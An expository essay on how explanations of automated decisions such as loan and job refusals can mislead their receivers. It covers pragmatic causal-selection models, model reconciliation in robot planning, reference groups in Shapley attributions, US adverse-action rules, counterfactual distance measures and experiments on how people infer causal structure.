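Suppose Bob's own roof is thatched and he is wondering whether to replace it. He considers four causal structures equally likely: only thatch causes such fires, only drought does, both are needed, or either is enough. The third is correct. Replacing the roof always has a reward of 0. Keeping it has a reward of 1 if only drought causes fires, because he saves the expense of replacing it, and −1 in the other three cases.

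Harding and colleagues show that citing the thatch is more useful to him than citing the drought. To see by how much, we can treat Bob as a literal listener and set β to 1. Before he hears anything, his expected reward for keeping the roof is (−1 + 1 − 1 − 1)/4 = −0.5. The probability that he keeps it is therefore

e^(−0.5) / (e^0 + e^(−0.5)) = 0.607 / 1.607 = 0.378

Since the true reward for keeping the roof is −1, his average reward is −0.378. The explanation "because of the thatch" rules out the structure in which only drought matters, and his expected reward for keeping the roof falls to −1. The explanation "because of the drought" rules out the structure in which only thatch matters, and his expected reward for keeping the roof rises to (1 − 1 − 1)/3 = −0.333. The same calculation then gives the other two rows.

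| What Bob hears | Expected reward for keeping the roof | Probability that he keeps it | Average reward in the true situation | Gain over silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.5 | 0.378 | −0.378 | 0 |
| "Because of the thatch" | −1 | 0.269 | −0.269 | +0.11 |
| "Because of the drought" | −0.333 | 0.417 | −0.417 | −0.04 |

Both messages are true, and they are equally informative, since each rules out one of four equally likely structures. But the drought message leaves Bob worse off than silence, because it rules out a structure in which he ought to replace the roof. Telling him that both causes were needed would gain the same 0.11 as citing the thatch, so for this decision the fuller explanation isn't worth any extra effort.

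These effects are small, and they occur only because Bob is a little erratic. If he always chose the action with the highest expected reward, he would replace the roof in all three rows, and neither message would make a difference.

A pragmatic listener can lose much more. Suppose Bob believes that the explainer knows about his roof and always picks the more useful of the two messages. He then expects her to cite the drought only if thatch played no part. When she cites it, he becomes certain that his roof is safe and keeps it with probability 0.73, so his loss compared with silence grows from 0.04 to 0.35. If she had no idea that he owned a thatched house, it is hard to fault her. He wrongly assumed that she had chosen her words with his decision in mind. A company that sends the same kind of letter to thousands of applicants usually knows just as little about their decisions.

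Receivers often draw correct conclusions from what an explainer leaves out, though. In another of Harding and colleagues' examples, Bob arrives late to meet Charlie, whose birthday he forgot the week before, and finds Charlie cross. He asks Alice why, and she has time to name only one cause, so she says, "Because you were late." Bob already knew that his lateness was a cause, but he now concludes that forgetting the birthday wasn't, because Alice would have mentioned it. So an explanation can be good even if it cites only a cause that the receiver already knows.

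### Different ideas of what is normal

The explainer often does not know what decision the receiver faces. For these cases, Harding and colleagues use a stand-in called a manipulation game. The receiver picks one cause to change, and his score is based on how often that change would affect whether a house burns down. The score covers houses with and without thatch, in drought and out of it, and weights each combination by how common it is.

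If a fire requires both thatch and drought, changing the roof makes a difference only during a drought, so the score for picking thatch is the frequency of drought. If either one is enough, changing the roof makes a difference only when there is no drought, so the score is 1 minus that frequency. The scores for picking drought depend on the frequency of thatch in the same way.

Now suppose the explainer and the receiver have different statistical norms. The explainer thinks thatch is rare (0.1) and drought is common (0.6), while the receiver thinks the reverse. Each assumes the other agrees.

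| | If it takes both | If either is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Explainer's score for changing the thatch | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Explainer's score for changing the drought | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Receiver's score for changing the thatch | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Receiver's score for changing the drought | 0.6 | 0.4 |

A literal listener with the original four structures in mind will try to change whichever cause he hears cited. If he hears "thatch", for example, three structures remain. Changing the thatch scores 1 in one of them, and its scores in the other two always add up to 1, so the average is 2/3, against 1/3 for changing the drought. The explainer should therefore cite the cause that is more worth changing. By her figures, that is the thatch if both causes are needed and the drought if either is enough. More generally, she should cite the rarer cause in a conjunctive case and the more common one in a disjunctive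 case. Harding and colleagues note that people choose causes this way in experiments, and that Lara Kirfel and colleagues found that listeners can reason backwards from the choice.

The fire did need both thatch and drought, so the explainer says, "Because of the thatch." The receiver thinks drought is the rarer cause, so he would expect the explainer to cite the drought if the fire had needed both. He therefore rules that out and is left with two possibilities: only thatch matters, or either cause is enough. If he then learns from the fire service that the drought also played a part, he concludes that either would have been enough. He is now certain of something false, although everyone told him the truth. His only mistake was to assume that the explainer agreed with him about which cause is rarer.

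The result depends on which cause each side thinks is rarer and on how strictly the explainer follows the rule, but not on the exact frequencies. If her rationality parameter is 1, she often cites the less useful cause, and a receiver who knows this would end up only 62% confident that either cause was enough.

The same thing can happen when a bank refuses a loan. Suppose an applicant has been in her job for less than a year and has a large credit-card balance. The bank refuses only people with both, so it would have lent to her if she had been in the job longer or owed less on the card. Large balances are common among the bank's applicants and new jobs are rare, so the loan officer writes, "Because you have been in your job for less than a year." But in the applicant's trade people change jobs often, and hardly anyone she knows carries a balance. She reasons that the bank would not cite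 something as ordinary as a new job unless it was enough for a refusal by itself. She therefore sees no point in paying off the card and waits a year, when she could have paid it off and reapplied the following month.

The loan officer could have written, "We would have lent to you if you had been in your job for a year, or if you had owed less on your card." This gives the applicant the causal structure, so she doesn't have to infer it from which cause the bank chose to mention. A counterfactual that mentioned only the job would be just as true, but she would not learn from it that owing less on her card would also have been enough.

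### Correcting the receiver's model

Researchers in automated planning, who write software that works out sequences of actions for robots, look for the smallest correction to the receiver's beliefs that would make sense of the decision. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) starts from two models of the same task, the robot's and the person's. Each specifies the starting point, the goal, and every action's requirements, effects and cost. The robot follows the lowest-cost plan in its own model. If that plan isn't the lowest-cost one in the person's model, or wouldn't work there at all, she will find it puzzling.

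An explanation is then a set of corrections to the person's model, each of which brings it closer to the robot's. It is complete if the robot's plan π is the cheapest in the corrected model M:

C(π, M) = C\*(M)

C(π, M) is the cost of plan π in model M, and C\*(M) is the lowest cost of any plan in M. The shortest complete explanation is called "minimally complete".

One example is a robot called Fetch, which has to tuck in its arm and lower its body before it moves. Tucking in the arm also lowers the body. To carry a block across a room, Fetch picks it up, tucks in its arm, moves and puts the block down. A person who knows of neither requirement thinks tucking in the arm is wasted effort. She only needs to be told that moving requires a tucked arm to see why Fetch does it.

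To find such an explanation, the software starts from the person's model, tries corrections one at a time, and recomputes the best plan after each one, until it reaches a model in which the robot's plan is the best. Ten differences between the models give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible corrected models, so the search slows quickly as differences are added. In one block-stacking problem it took 18 seconds with three differences and nearly two hours with ten. The share of differences that must be corrected varies widely. In one set of test problems, one or two corrections out of ten were enough, but another set required four or all five out of five.

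The idea also applies beyond robots. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) describes it more generally as correcting the user's model until the user and system agree on some property of the decision, and *Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) discusses it as a standard for explaining neural networks.

Suppose Nora is wrong about three things. She thinks the system scores competence, that it takes her experience into account, and that the company's staff usually stay for about two years. Correcting only the first belief is not enough, because an applicant who stayed eighteen months in her last job would hardly stand out at a company where people stay for two years. Correcting the first and third is enough, even if she keeps her belief about experience. The company could say: "We score applicants by how long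 they are likely to stay, and our staff usually stay for ten years." This is an exact version of the modest matching claim, since the two models can still differ as long as they agree about this decision.

An explanation that leaves some of the receiver's beliefs uncorrected can fail when she learns more. Suppose the person watching Fetch discovers that moving also requires a lowered body. She doesn't know that tucking in the arm lowers it, so the plan now seems to be missing a step. Chakraborti and colleagues therefore define a longer kind of explanation that no further correction can overturn. For Fetch, this explanation is that tucking in the arm lowers the body and that moving requires a lowered body. In their block-stacking problems, the software needed at least five minutes to find such an explanation, compared with at most about two minutes for a minimally complete one.

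Even this stronger kind of explanation would not correct Nora's belief about experience. It can leave out the fact that the system ignores experience, because learning this would not make her rejection puzzling again. But if she plans to reapply, she needs to know it before she spends a year gaining experience. Which of her beliefs the company has to correct depends on how she will use the explanation, and the definition of reconciliation doesn't include that.

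Reconciliation changes the person's model, which includes goals, but by these Chakraborti and colleagues mostly mean the person's beliefs about the robot's goals. Nora would only have to learn what the company values, and could disagree with it and keep her own values. They add that the person may respond by arguing for a change to the robot's model.

### Tests of reconciliation with people

In a follow-up study also called *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) tested these explanations in a mock search-and-rescue task. A robot inside a damaged building plans its route, while a human commander outside has a map from before the disaster.

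In the first experiment, 22 participants took the robot's place. They saw the true map, the commander's outdated map and a route, and marked corrections on the outdated map to convince the commander that the route was right. The twelve who were not told to be brief mostly marked every difference between the maps. The ten who were told to use as little information as they could mostly produced minimally complete explanations. So people do give this kind of explanation, at least when the experimenter asks them to correct a map and be brief. Participants were more confident that the corrections were necessary than that they were sufficient, and many added written notes, some of which compared the cost of the route with alternatives.

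In the second experiment, 27 participants took the commander's place and judged whether the robot's routes were the best possible or merely workable. They gained 50 points for a correct judgement and lost 20 for a wrong one, and each explanation they requested took 5 points off their score. Those who asked for an explanation usually judged correctly. But after a complete explanation, the correct answer was always that the route was the best possible, so anyone who simply trusted the robot would also have scored well. Participants also mostly answered correctly when the explanation established only that the route would work, which is some evidence that they were not simply trusting the robot.

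The researchers also tried having the robot take the route the commander would expect, which avoids the mismatch. Participants asked for explanations much less often, though still about a third of the time, but the average cost of a route rose from 5.5 to 16. A company could likewise replace its model with a rule that applicants already expect, and accept worse predictions.

These experiments were a favourable test because the researchers had drawn both maps and knew exactly where they differed. Length alone also doesn't identify the best explanation, because several can be equally short, and *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* reports a finding that users value some of them more than others.

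### What the explainer has to know and want

Harding and colleagues assume that the explainer knows the true causal situation and wants only to help, and they say that future work could drop both assumptions. A company that fears a discrimination claim has other aims. If its letter mentions only Nora's short stay, when the system also penalised her for being a woman, she may interpret the letter as Bob interpreted Alice and conclude that nothing else mattered. The company can thus mislead her without writing anything false, by relying on the same way of reading that makes short explanations work.

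Even a helpful explainer might have reason to lie. Harding and colleagues' rule ranks messages only by usefulness and cost, so as written it doesn't exclude a false message that would lead the receiver to a better action. Chakraborti and colleagues exclude false corrections by requiring each correction to agree with the robot's model. They note that without this requirement the robot could give explanations that it "knows" to be untrue, and suggest white lies as a topic for research.

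Explainers are often poorly informed as well. A recruiter who passes on the factor that the software ranked highest may not know whether that factor was enough for a rejection or only contributed to it. Her choice of factor then reveals nothing about the causal structure, but a careful applicant would still draw conclusions about it from her choice.

Harding and colleagues also assume that the receiver knows all the variables and is unsure only about their values and how they are related. This doesn't fit Nora, because it had never occurred to her that the company might predict how long she would stay. They acknowledge that an explanation is often most useful when it introduces something the receiver had not thought of. Reconciliation handles such cases better, since a correction can add a fact or requirement missing from the receiver's model.

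Both approaches need an estimate of what the receiver believes. Harding and colleagues' explainer needs the receiver's prior probabilities and an idea of his decision, and in the manipulation game she also needs to know what he considers common. Chakraborti and colleagues assumed that the robot has the person's model and that the person can work out the best plan as well as the robot can. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) calls the first assumption unrealistic for robots that assist people, because users would find it cumbersome to spell out everything they believe. It uses a language model to predict from the user's question where the person's model differs from the robot's, so the explanation depends on the accuracy of that prediction. If the company wrongly guessed that Nora knew how long its staff usually stay, it would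 leave that fact out, and she still wouldn't understand her rejection.

The explainer can also let receivers ask about whatever puzzles them. In *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021), the user's questions add constraints to the planning problem. Sarwar (2026), in *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems*, uses such questions to generate a hypothetical plan and shows how it differs from the original. Similarly, Nora could ask what would have happened with another year of experience, and the company could run the system again and tell her that nothing would have changed. The company would not have to guess what she believes. But she can ask only about things that occur to her, so if she is sure that the system uses only education and experience, she will not ask about how long she held her last job.

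## The comparison hidden inside an explanation method

The loan officer who wrote "Because you have been in your job for less than a year" misled the applicant because the two of them had different ideas of how common new jobs and large card balances are. Software that calculates which inputs mattered most can cause the same problem, because it also compares the applicant with somebody, and whoever sets it up chooses the comparison, often without telling the applicant.

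### Shapley values

Many feature attributions are Shapley values, which in cooperative game theory divide a team's winnings among its players. *The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) describes how to apply them to a model. The players are the inputs, and the winnings are the difference between the applicant's score and that of a reference case.

To calculate the values, start with the reference case and replace its inputs with the applicant's, one at a time. Each replacement changes the score, and the change counts as that input's contribution. Because the change can depend on which inputs came earlier, the method averages it over every possible order:

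φᵢ = average over all orders of [score just after replacing input *i* − score just before]

The contributions add up to the applicant's score minus the reference score. When the reference is a group, the method repeats the calculation for each member and averages the results.

In an additive score, each input earns points regardless of the other inputs. Replacing input *i* then changes the total by the same amount in every order, namely the applicant's points for *i* minus the reference case's points for *i*. Averaging over the group gives

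φᵢ = applicant's points for *i* − group's average points for *i*

A Shapley value of −25 for payment history means only that the applicant scored 25 points below the comparison group's average on payment history. The same record might have a value of −10 when compared with another group.

The reference also matters when inputs interact. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) gives the example of a model that multiplies two inputs, in a case where both equal 1. The bank that refuses only people with both a new job and a large card balance works the same way. If the reference is someone with neither, each factor gets half the blame, because whichever one is added second triggers the refusal. If the reference is someone with a new job and a small balance, the applicant's card balance gets all the blame. Both calculations are correct. With the first reference, each factor would also get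 half the blame if either one alone were enough for a refusal, so an even split doesn't tell the applicant whether paying off the card would have helped.

### One applicant, three main reasons

Suppose a bank awards points for payment history, length of credit history and credit use, with more points for using less of the available credit. It lends to anyone with at least 165 points. An applicant gets 60, 20 and 40 points, a total of 120, so the bank refuses her. The table shows three possible comparisons, with her Shapley values in brackets.

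| Compared with | Payment history | Length of history | Credit use | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all applicants | 70 (−10) | 45 (−25) | 45 (−5) | Length of history |
| Average of applicants who just passed | 85 (−25) | 35 (−15) | 50 (−10) | Payment history |
| Her own points last year | 60 (0) | 18 (+2) | 75 (−35) | Credit use |

All three reasons are correct, but they answer different questions. Length of history most distinguishes her from applicants in general, and payment history most distinguishes her from people who barely qualified. Credit use explains why her score has fallen since last year.

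Suppose the bank compares her with all applicants and writes "length of credit history", but she assumes it compared her with people who got loans. She concludes that she mostly has to wait. In fact, she is further behind those people on payment history, so she should above all pay her bills on time.

If the bank compares her with people who just passed, it gives "payment history" as the reason. She remembers having a better score last year and assumes her payment record has got worse. She searches her statements for a missed payment, finds none, and disputes her record with the credit bureau. She does nothing about the card balance that lowered her score by 35 points.

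Or suppose an app that tracks her score reports "credit use", meaning that this is what changed, but she takes it to be the main reason for the refusal. She pays down her card until she has 75 points for credit use again. Her total rises to 155, and the bank refuses her a second time. She was 45 points short, and none of the gaps in the table is that large. Knowing which comparison lay behind an attribution still wouldn't tell her what would get her the loan.

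The arithmetic proves that the reasons differ, but the applicant's reactions are only plausible guesses. Real applicants might have no comparison in mind, or might ask the bank what it meant. Only experiments can establish how often people misread attributions in these ways.

### Which comparisons a US lender may use

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require American lenders to give reasons for refusing credit. *Comment for 1002.9*, part of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary on the regulation, allows a lender that uses a scoring system to choose its own method of selecting reasons. The lender may cite the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for applicants at or slightly above the pass mark. It may instead use the average for all applicants, or any other method that produces results substantially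 similar to either of these.

The bank in the example could therefore give either payment history or length of history as its main reason. The comparison with last year would not qualify, because its results are unlike those of either other comparison. With only three factors, the bank might list them all. But a model may have dozens, and according to the commentary, more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant, so the choice of comparison can also determine which factors she hears about.

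The commentary does not require the lender to tell her which comparison it used, or even how a factor counted against her. The lender may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) show in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* that this can leave the reason ambiguous. If a model favours people who have spent two to four years in their job over people who have spent five or more, "length of employment" could mean too short or too long. They also point out that neither of the suggested comparisons measures the distance to the pass mark, and that it is unclear whether lenders use these methods.

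A rule of April 2026 overhauled Regulation B but kept these provisions and left the commentary on comparisons unchanged. According to the CFPB's summary in *12 CFR Part 1002*, the rule removed liability for policies with discriminatory effects, narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants, and restricted lending programmes for disadvantaged groups. It took effect on 21 July, according to *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), a report to Congress by the Government Accountability Office. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that two organisations sued in October over three protections that the CFPB had removed or narrowed.

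### Choosing what counts as normal

Merrick and Taly connect reference groups with norm theory, psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dale Miller's account of how people judge an event by comparing it with the alternatives it brings to mind. A reference group works as a norm because it supplies those alternatives. The average of all applicants is a statistical norm, while the average of those who narrowly passed is closer to a prescriptive norm because it reflects what the bank requires.

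Merrick and Taly think the receiver should choose the comparison group deliberately, by asking a contrastive question. For example, if grading software gives a student's work a B+, the receiver should compare it with work that got an A−, not with everything the class submitted.

They tried this on a model trained on data from Lending Club, an American online lender. The model gave a high-income borrower a default score of 0.28, high enough for a rejection. The borrower's credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio each contributed 0.00 when the application was compared with all applications, but 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03 when it was compared with accepted ones. The number of recently opened accounts contributed most in both cases, at 0.10 and 0.11. Changing the comparison group doesn't always change the main reason, but a borrower who saw only the first comparison would wrongly conclude that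 income and debt had played no part in the rejection.

Some comparison groups are irrelevant. One method draws reference values at random from the whole range of each input. When Merrick and Taly applied it to a model that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, nearly all the attribution went to capital gains, though the person in question had none, as did more than 90% of the people in the data. The method had compared this person with imaginary people, almost all of whom had capital gains.

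An average over a sensible group can also mislead. In a model of hourly bicycle rentals, the time of day contributed an average of 3 rentals to a prediction of 210. Yet when the prediction was compared with one reference case at a time, the time of day contributed more than any other input in over 60% of the comparisons. It raised the prediction relative to some hours and lowered it relative to others, so its contributions mostly cancelled out in the average.

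Philosophers of probability call a similar difficulty the reference class problem. A fifty-year-old smoker who runs marathons belongs to several groups with different death rates, and it isn't obvious which rate gives his own chance of dying this year. For attributions, the tempting solution of using the most similar people has a serious drawback. If everyone in the reference group shares one of the applicant's characteristics, replacing that input changes nothing, so its Shapley value is zero however much weight the model gives it. If the company compared Nora only with other women, it could truthfully report that, relative to this group, her gender had contributed nothing to her rejection.

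Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, found a milder version of this in simulated credit records. One declined applicant had a recent serious delinquency (a badly overdue debt) and was using 53% of their available revolving credit, such as credit cards. The delinquency contributed most to the gap in scores when the applicant was compared with a broad sample of people who had narrowly passed. Revolving credit use contributed most when the comparison was with passing applicants who had more similar delinquency histories and used 27% of their revolving credit on average. Both groups had passed, so choosing to compare the applicant with successful applicants doesn't determine which factor is the main reason. The broad sample better shows what held this applicant back, while the similar group may better show what people with the same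 past problem did differently.

Sudjianto and Burakov also distinguish an attribution from evidence about risk. Once a bank knows about someone's late payments, their credit use may add little evidence about whether they will default, even if it accounts for much of the gap in scores. An applicant who takes "credit use" to mean that the bank learned from their card balance that they are a bad risk may be wrong.

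The way a method handles missing inputs is another hidden choice. Merrick and Taly imagine a removals firm whose system recommends every man and no women, regardless of how well they lift. Half the applicants are men who lift well, 40% are men who don't, and 10% are women who don't. Suppose the system recommends a man who lifts well. Replacing his inputs with those of randomly chosen applicants gives 0.10 to his gender and nothing to his lifting. But one version of SHAP, a popular method for computing Shapley values, fills in the missing inputs only from people who share the inputs already known. Every good lifter in the data is a man, so knowing that he lifts well is enough to predict the recommendation, and gender and lifting get 0.05 each. A woman who saw that attribution might wrongly think the system gives lifting as much weight as gender.

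### Testing and naming the comparison

According to *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), a neutral reference point rarely exists for tabular data, which includes most applicants' records, and the choice between zero, the mean and the median can fundamentally change an attribution. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) notes that repeated runs with different background data can produce different explanations of the same output.

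Some researchers choose the comparison group by a rule. *Explaining Deep Learning-based Anomaly Detection in Energy Consumption Data* (2025) explains each unusual reading by comparing it with the most similar cases in the data. This avoids irrelevant comparisons but assumes that the receiver wants to know how the reading differs from similar ones.

*RelShap* (2026) calls the effect of background data negligible for a choice between the training data and the full dataset, which it assumes have similar distributions. Two such samples have similar averages, so the attributions could hardly have differed much. All applicants and applicants who just passed are different populations, so this finding doesn't cover the choice between them. *RelShap* also cites earlier work in which manipulated or heavily skewed background data substantially distorted explanations.

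Testing which attribution is most faithful may not identify the right comparison group. *OperatorSHAP* (2026), which explains models used in physics simulations, compared two baselines, or reference inputs, and found that the choice had no meaningful effect on measured faithfulness, although attributions from different baselines need not be correlated. If credit models behave similarly, a bank cannot use such a test to choose the group. *OperatorSHAP* recommends reporting the baseline with the attribution, because the question being answered depends on the baseline.

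Tests of faithfulness depend on comparisons too. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, discuss two common tests for explanations that pick out a few inputs. One keeps only those inputs and checks whether the output stays the same, while the other deletes them and checks whether the output changes. Suppose a bank refuses an applicant who has a new job and a large card balance, and its explanation cites only the new job. If the bank refuses only people with both, the explanation passes the deletion test but fails the other, because a new job alone isn't enough for a refusal. If either factor is enough, the results are reversed.

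Shanklin and colleagues argue that evaluators must justify their choice of test by what the explanation claims and what people will use it for. When they examined an American bank's proposed procedure for selecting reasons, they found that the setting justified some of the procedure's choices and left others open. They also discuss Jacovi and Goldberg's earlier proposal that an explanation must be faithful to the causal chain people attribute to it. If Jacovi and Goldberg are right, even an explanation's faithfulness depends partly on the receiver. For example, "payment history" alone could faithfully explain why the applicant fell short of people who barely passed, but not why her score had dropped.

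Naming the comparison group removes most of this ambiguity. The bank could write, "Compared with people who just qualified, you lost the most points on payment history." Anyone with access to the scores can check that sentence without knowing what the applicant assumes. She may still misread it, but she no longer has to guess which group she is being compared with.

Naming the comparison group also makes it harder for a company to choose the attribution that suits it best without anyone noticing. Bove, Laugel and colleagues (2024) point out in *Why do explanations fail?* that faithful explanations can contradict one another because of settings the user doesn't know about, and that a malicious developer can pick the one that makes an unfair decision look reasonable.

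### What a counterfactual takes for granted

A counterfactual seems to avoid the problem, because it states what would have met the bank's own requirement. But software that looks for the smallest sufficient change has to compare unlike things, such as dollars of income and years in a job. Wachter and colleagues left the choice of distance measure to the particular case. Barocas and colleagues report that most later work divides each change by a measure of how much that input varies in the training data:

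distance = sum over inputs *k* of |change in *k*| / MADₖ

MADₖ is the median absolute deviation, the median distance between people's values for input *k* and the middle value. The method therefore still depends on the group, whose spread sets the scale for input *k*.

Barocas and colleagues imagine two lenders. In one lender's data, a year in a job is equivalent to $5,000 of income, and in the other's it is equivalent to $10,000. Suppose an applicant would qualify at either lender with $7,000 more income or one more year in her job. The first lender tells her to stay in her job another year, which is the smaller change because $7,000 counts as 1.4 years. The second tells her to earn more, because there $7,000 counts as only 0.7 years. Neither scale reflects how hard each change would be for her, which depends on her circumstances.

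Counterfactuals also assume that a loan applicant can change one input and leave the others alone. Suppose a lender tells her that it would have approved the loan if she had earned $5,000 more. Moving to a better-paid job would reset her time in the job to zero, and the lender may refuse her again. If she waits for a raise instead, her time in the job increases too, so a smaller raise might be enough. She can't account for this if the lender hasn't told her that length of employment matters.

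The advice may also conflict with the rest of her life. Someone who is about to change jobs for better health insurance probably won't stay put to improve a credit application. A higher income would help her in many ways besides getting the loan, so she might prefer to aim for that even if the software finds a smaller change.

The model may also change while she acts on the advice, since lenders regularly retrain their models. Wachter and colleagues therefore wanted the law to treat a counterfactual as a promise that the lender must keep. "Approved" may also cover several interest rates. An applicant who wants a cheap loan may learn only how to qualify for an expensive one, and the lender could choose whichever target is most profitable.

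A lender could tailor its advice better if it knew about an applicant's health, family and plans. Barocas and colleagues object that collecting this information would invade her privacy, and that lenders, unlike lawyers, have no duty to act in her interest. Offering many counterfactuals would let her choose for herself, but enough of them would reveal the model, which lenders usually want to keep secret. But a lender could state some of the assumptions in a single sentence: "We would have approved this loan if you had earned $5,000 more in your present job, but changing jobs may count against you."

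## Experiments on how people read everyday explanations

The loan applicant waited a year before reapplying because she assumed the bank would not cite something as ordinary as a new job unless it was enough for a refusal by itself. She is a made-up example, so her mistake matters only if real people read explanations this way. Psychologists have tested this, mostly in experiments involving billiard balls, switches and urns.

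### Which cause people cite

Most events have many causes, and people usually mention one or two. Lightning and oxygen both contribute to a forest fire, but hardly anyone says that the oxygen caused it. In 1986 the psychologists Hilton and Slugoski argued that people pick out the abnormal condition as the cause. Later experiments supported this for rare events and for events that break a rule. For decades, researchers assumed that people always prefer abnormal causes.

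In some experiments with written stories, people preferred the normal cause. But such stories often featured someone behaving badly, so participants may have been assigning blame rather than judging causes. *Expectations affect physical causation judgments* (Gerstenberg and Icard, 2020) replaced the people with animated billiard balls. Balls A and B roll towards ball E, and each has to get past a blocker. One blocker lets a ball through 80% of the time and the other 20%. E goes through a gate only if both balls hit it in the conjunctive version, while one hit is enough in the disjunctive version.

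Participants watched ten clips to learn how often each blocker let a ball through. They then saw both balls get through and E pass the gate, and had to say which ball's success explained why E passed. In the conjunctive version they tended to choose the ball that had been unlikely to get through, and in the disjunctive version the ball that had been likely to. Harding and colleagues derive this pattern from what would be useful to a listener. Blame is a poor explanation for it because people don't hold billiard balls responsible for what happens.

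People also prefer abnormal causes when they judge events that have not happened yet. In four experiments reported in *Norms Affect Prospective Causal Judgments* (Henne, O'Neill and colleagues, 2021), people more often chose the norm-violating factor as the cause.

### What people infer from the choice

If people choose which cause to mention in a regular way, a receiver can use that choice to infer things the explanation doesn't state. *Inference From Explanation* (Kirfel, Icard and Gerstenberg, 2022) gives the example of Suzy, who needs to pass both anatomy and physiology to get into medical school. Her flatmate remembers that she is good at one subject and bad at the other, but not which is which. Suzy announces that she got in because she passed anatomy. Most people would guess that anatomy was her bad subject, although she didn't say so.

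For their first experiment, Kirfel and colleagues recruited 210 people online and kept the 154 who passed comprehension checks. Some saw the billiard balls. Others saw two employees who share an office with a motion detector. The boss tells one of them to come in the next morning and the other to stay away, but both come in and the alarm goes off. In the conjunctive version it takes two people to set off the alarm, and in the disjunctive version one is enough. The office scene tests a prescriptive norm, because one employee breaks a rule, while the billiard scene tests a statistical one.

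Each participant first chose an explanation for the scene. Overall, 89% cited the abnormal cause in the conjunctive version, compared with 32% in the disjunctive one. Participants then learned that Ben, a fictional participant, had watched a similar scene and cited a particular ball or employee. They knew whether Ben's scene was conjunctive or disjunctive, but had to judge whether the cause he cited was normal or abnormal.

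| Scene | Cited the abnormal cause themselves | Took Ben's cause to be abnormal |
|---|---|---|
| Conjunctive, billiard balls | 93% | 90% |
| Conjunctive, office | 87% | 91% |
| Disjunctive, billiard balls | 27% | 43% |
| Disjunctive, office | 37% | 41% |

The average answer was 85 in the conjunctive version and 41 in the disjunctive one, on a scale where 100 meant certainty that Ben's cause was abnormal. So receivers drew a confident conclusion when both causes were needed and a tentative one when either was enough. The type of norm made no detectable difference.

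Participants tended to interpret Ben's explanation as the one they would have given. This fits the idea that people interpret others by imagining themselves in their place. But every participant had chosen an explanation shortly before reading Ben's, so a wish to be consistent may have brought their interpretations closer to their own choices.

The second experiment, with 143 participants out of 213 recruited, is closer to the loan applicant's situation. Receivers now knew which cause was abnormal and had to infer the causal structure. In their own explanations, 87% cited the abnormal cause in the conjunctive version and 33% in the disjunctive one. Participants put the chance that both causes were needed at 74 out of 100 on average when Ben cited the abnormal cause, and at 27 when he cited the normal one.

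Kirfel and colleagues compare these answers with Bayes' rule. Suppose a receiver starts out thinking the two structures equally likely and expects Ben to choose as the participants did. When Ben cites the abnormal cause, the probability that it took both should be

0.87 / (0.87 + 0.33) = 0.725

which is very close to 74. For the normal cause they give 0.275, which also looks like a close match, but this figure is a slip. People cited the normal cause 13% of the time in the conjunctive version and 67% in the disjunctive one, so the rule gives 0.13 / (0.13 + 0.67) = 0.16. Receivers who heard the normal cause drew the right kind of conclusion but were more cautious than the frequencies warranted.

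Participants also varied more than the averages suggest. Only 80 of the 143 switched from the abnormal cause to the normal one as the structure changed. Another 44 cited the abnormal cause both times, 16 cited the normal cause both times, and 3 switched the other way. If a person always cites the abnormal cause, a receiver can't learn anything about the structure from that choice, but one who expects the usual pattern will still infer that both causes were needed. Two people who agree about what is normal can therefore still misread each other because they have different habits of explaining.

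Those who never switched did draw weaker conclusions from Ben's choice. Their average answers differed by about 31 points depending on which cause he cited, compared with 59 points for those who switched. Kirfel and colleagues also explain this with Bayes' rule, but the same error affects their calculation. The rule predicts a difference of about 50 points both for people who switched and for people who always cited the abnormal cause, given the illustrative frequencies they use for each group.

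### What counts as normal

A rare bounce and a broken rule might have the same effect because people have a single notion of the normal that mixes what is average with what is ideal, as Bear and Knobe (2016) suggest in *Normality*. They asked 92 people about 20 matters, such as hours of television a day. Some participants estimated the average amount, some gave the ideal amount, and some said what amount was normal. For television, the mean answers were 4.0 hours for the average, 2.3 for the ideal and 3.0 for the normal. The normal amount fell between the other two for 14 of the 20 matters. Waiting times at the doctor's were an exception, with mean answers of 18 minutes for the average, 4 for the ideal and 18 for the normal.

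Bear and Knobe invented a hunting tool called a stagnar to rule out that people had just picked up this way of talking about familiar things. Participants saw a hundred stagnars, each graded for how well it worked, and then adjusted a picture until it looked like a normal one. Both the average length and the best length influenced the length they chose. When other participants had to produce an average stagnar instead, their answers did not shift towards the best length.

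This makes a mismatch over norms harder to repair. Nora and the company might agree that people in her trade stay two years on average but disagree about what is normal, because the company thinks people ought to stay for ten. Telling her the average would not tell her how long the company thinks people should stay.

The word "briefly" may be ambiguous in a similar way. Bear and Knobe also estimated the point at which people start to call an amount large, and found that it depended on the ideal as well as the average. The ideal had very little influence for the 20 familiar matters, but a clearer influence for the stagnars, where the researchers controlled both the lengths and the grades. The company would do better to write "eighteen months" and say how long it wants people to stay.

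### When the explainer does not choose as people do

Software that picks out a cause need not share the human habit. Suppose a bank refuses only applicants who have both a new job and a large card balance, and its software names one of the two at random. An applicant knows that it took both but has no idea which is rarer among the people who apply. If she expects the software to choose as people did in the first experiment, she thinks it would name the rarer factor 89% of the time. The probability that the named factor is the rarer one is then, for her,

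(0.89 × 0.5) / (0.89 × 0.5 + 0.11 × 0.5) = 0.89

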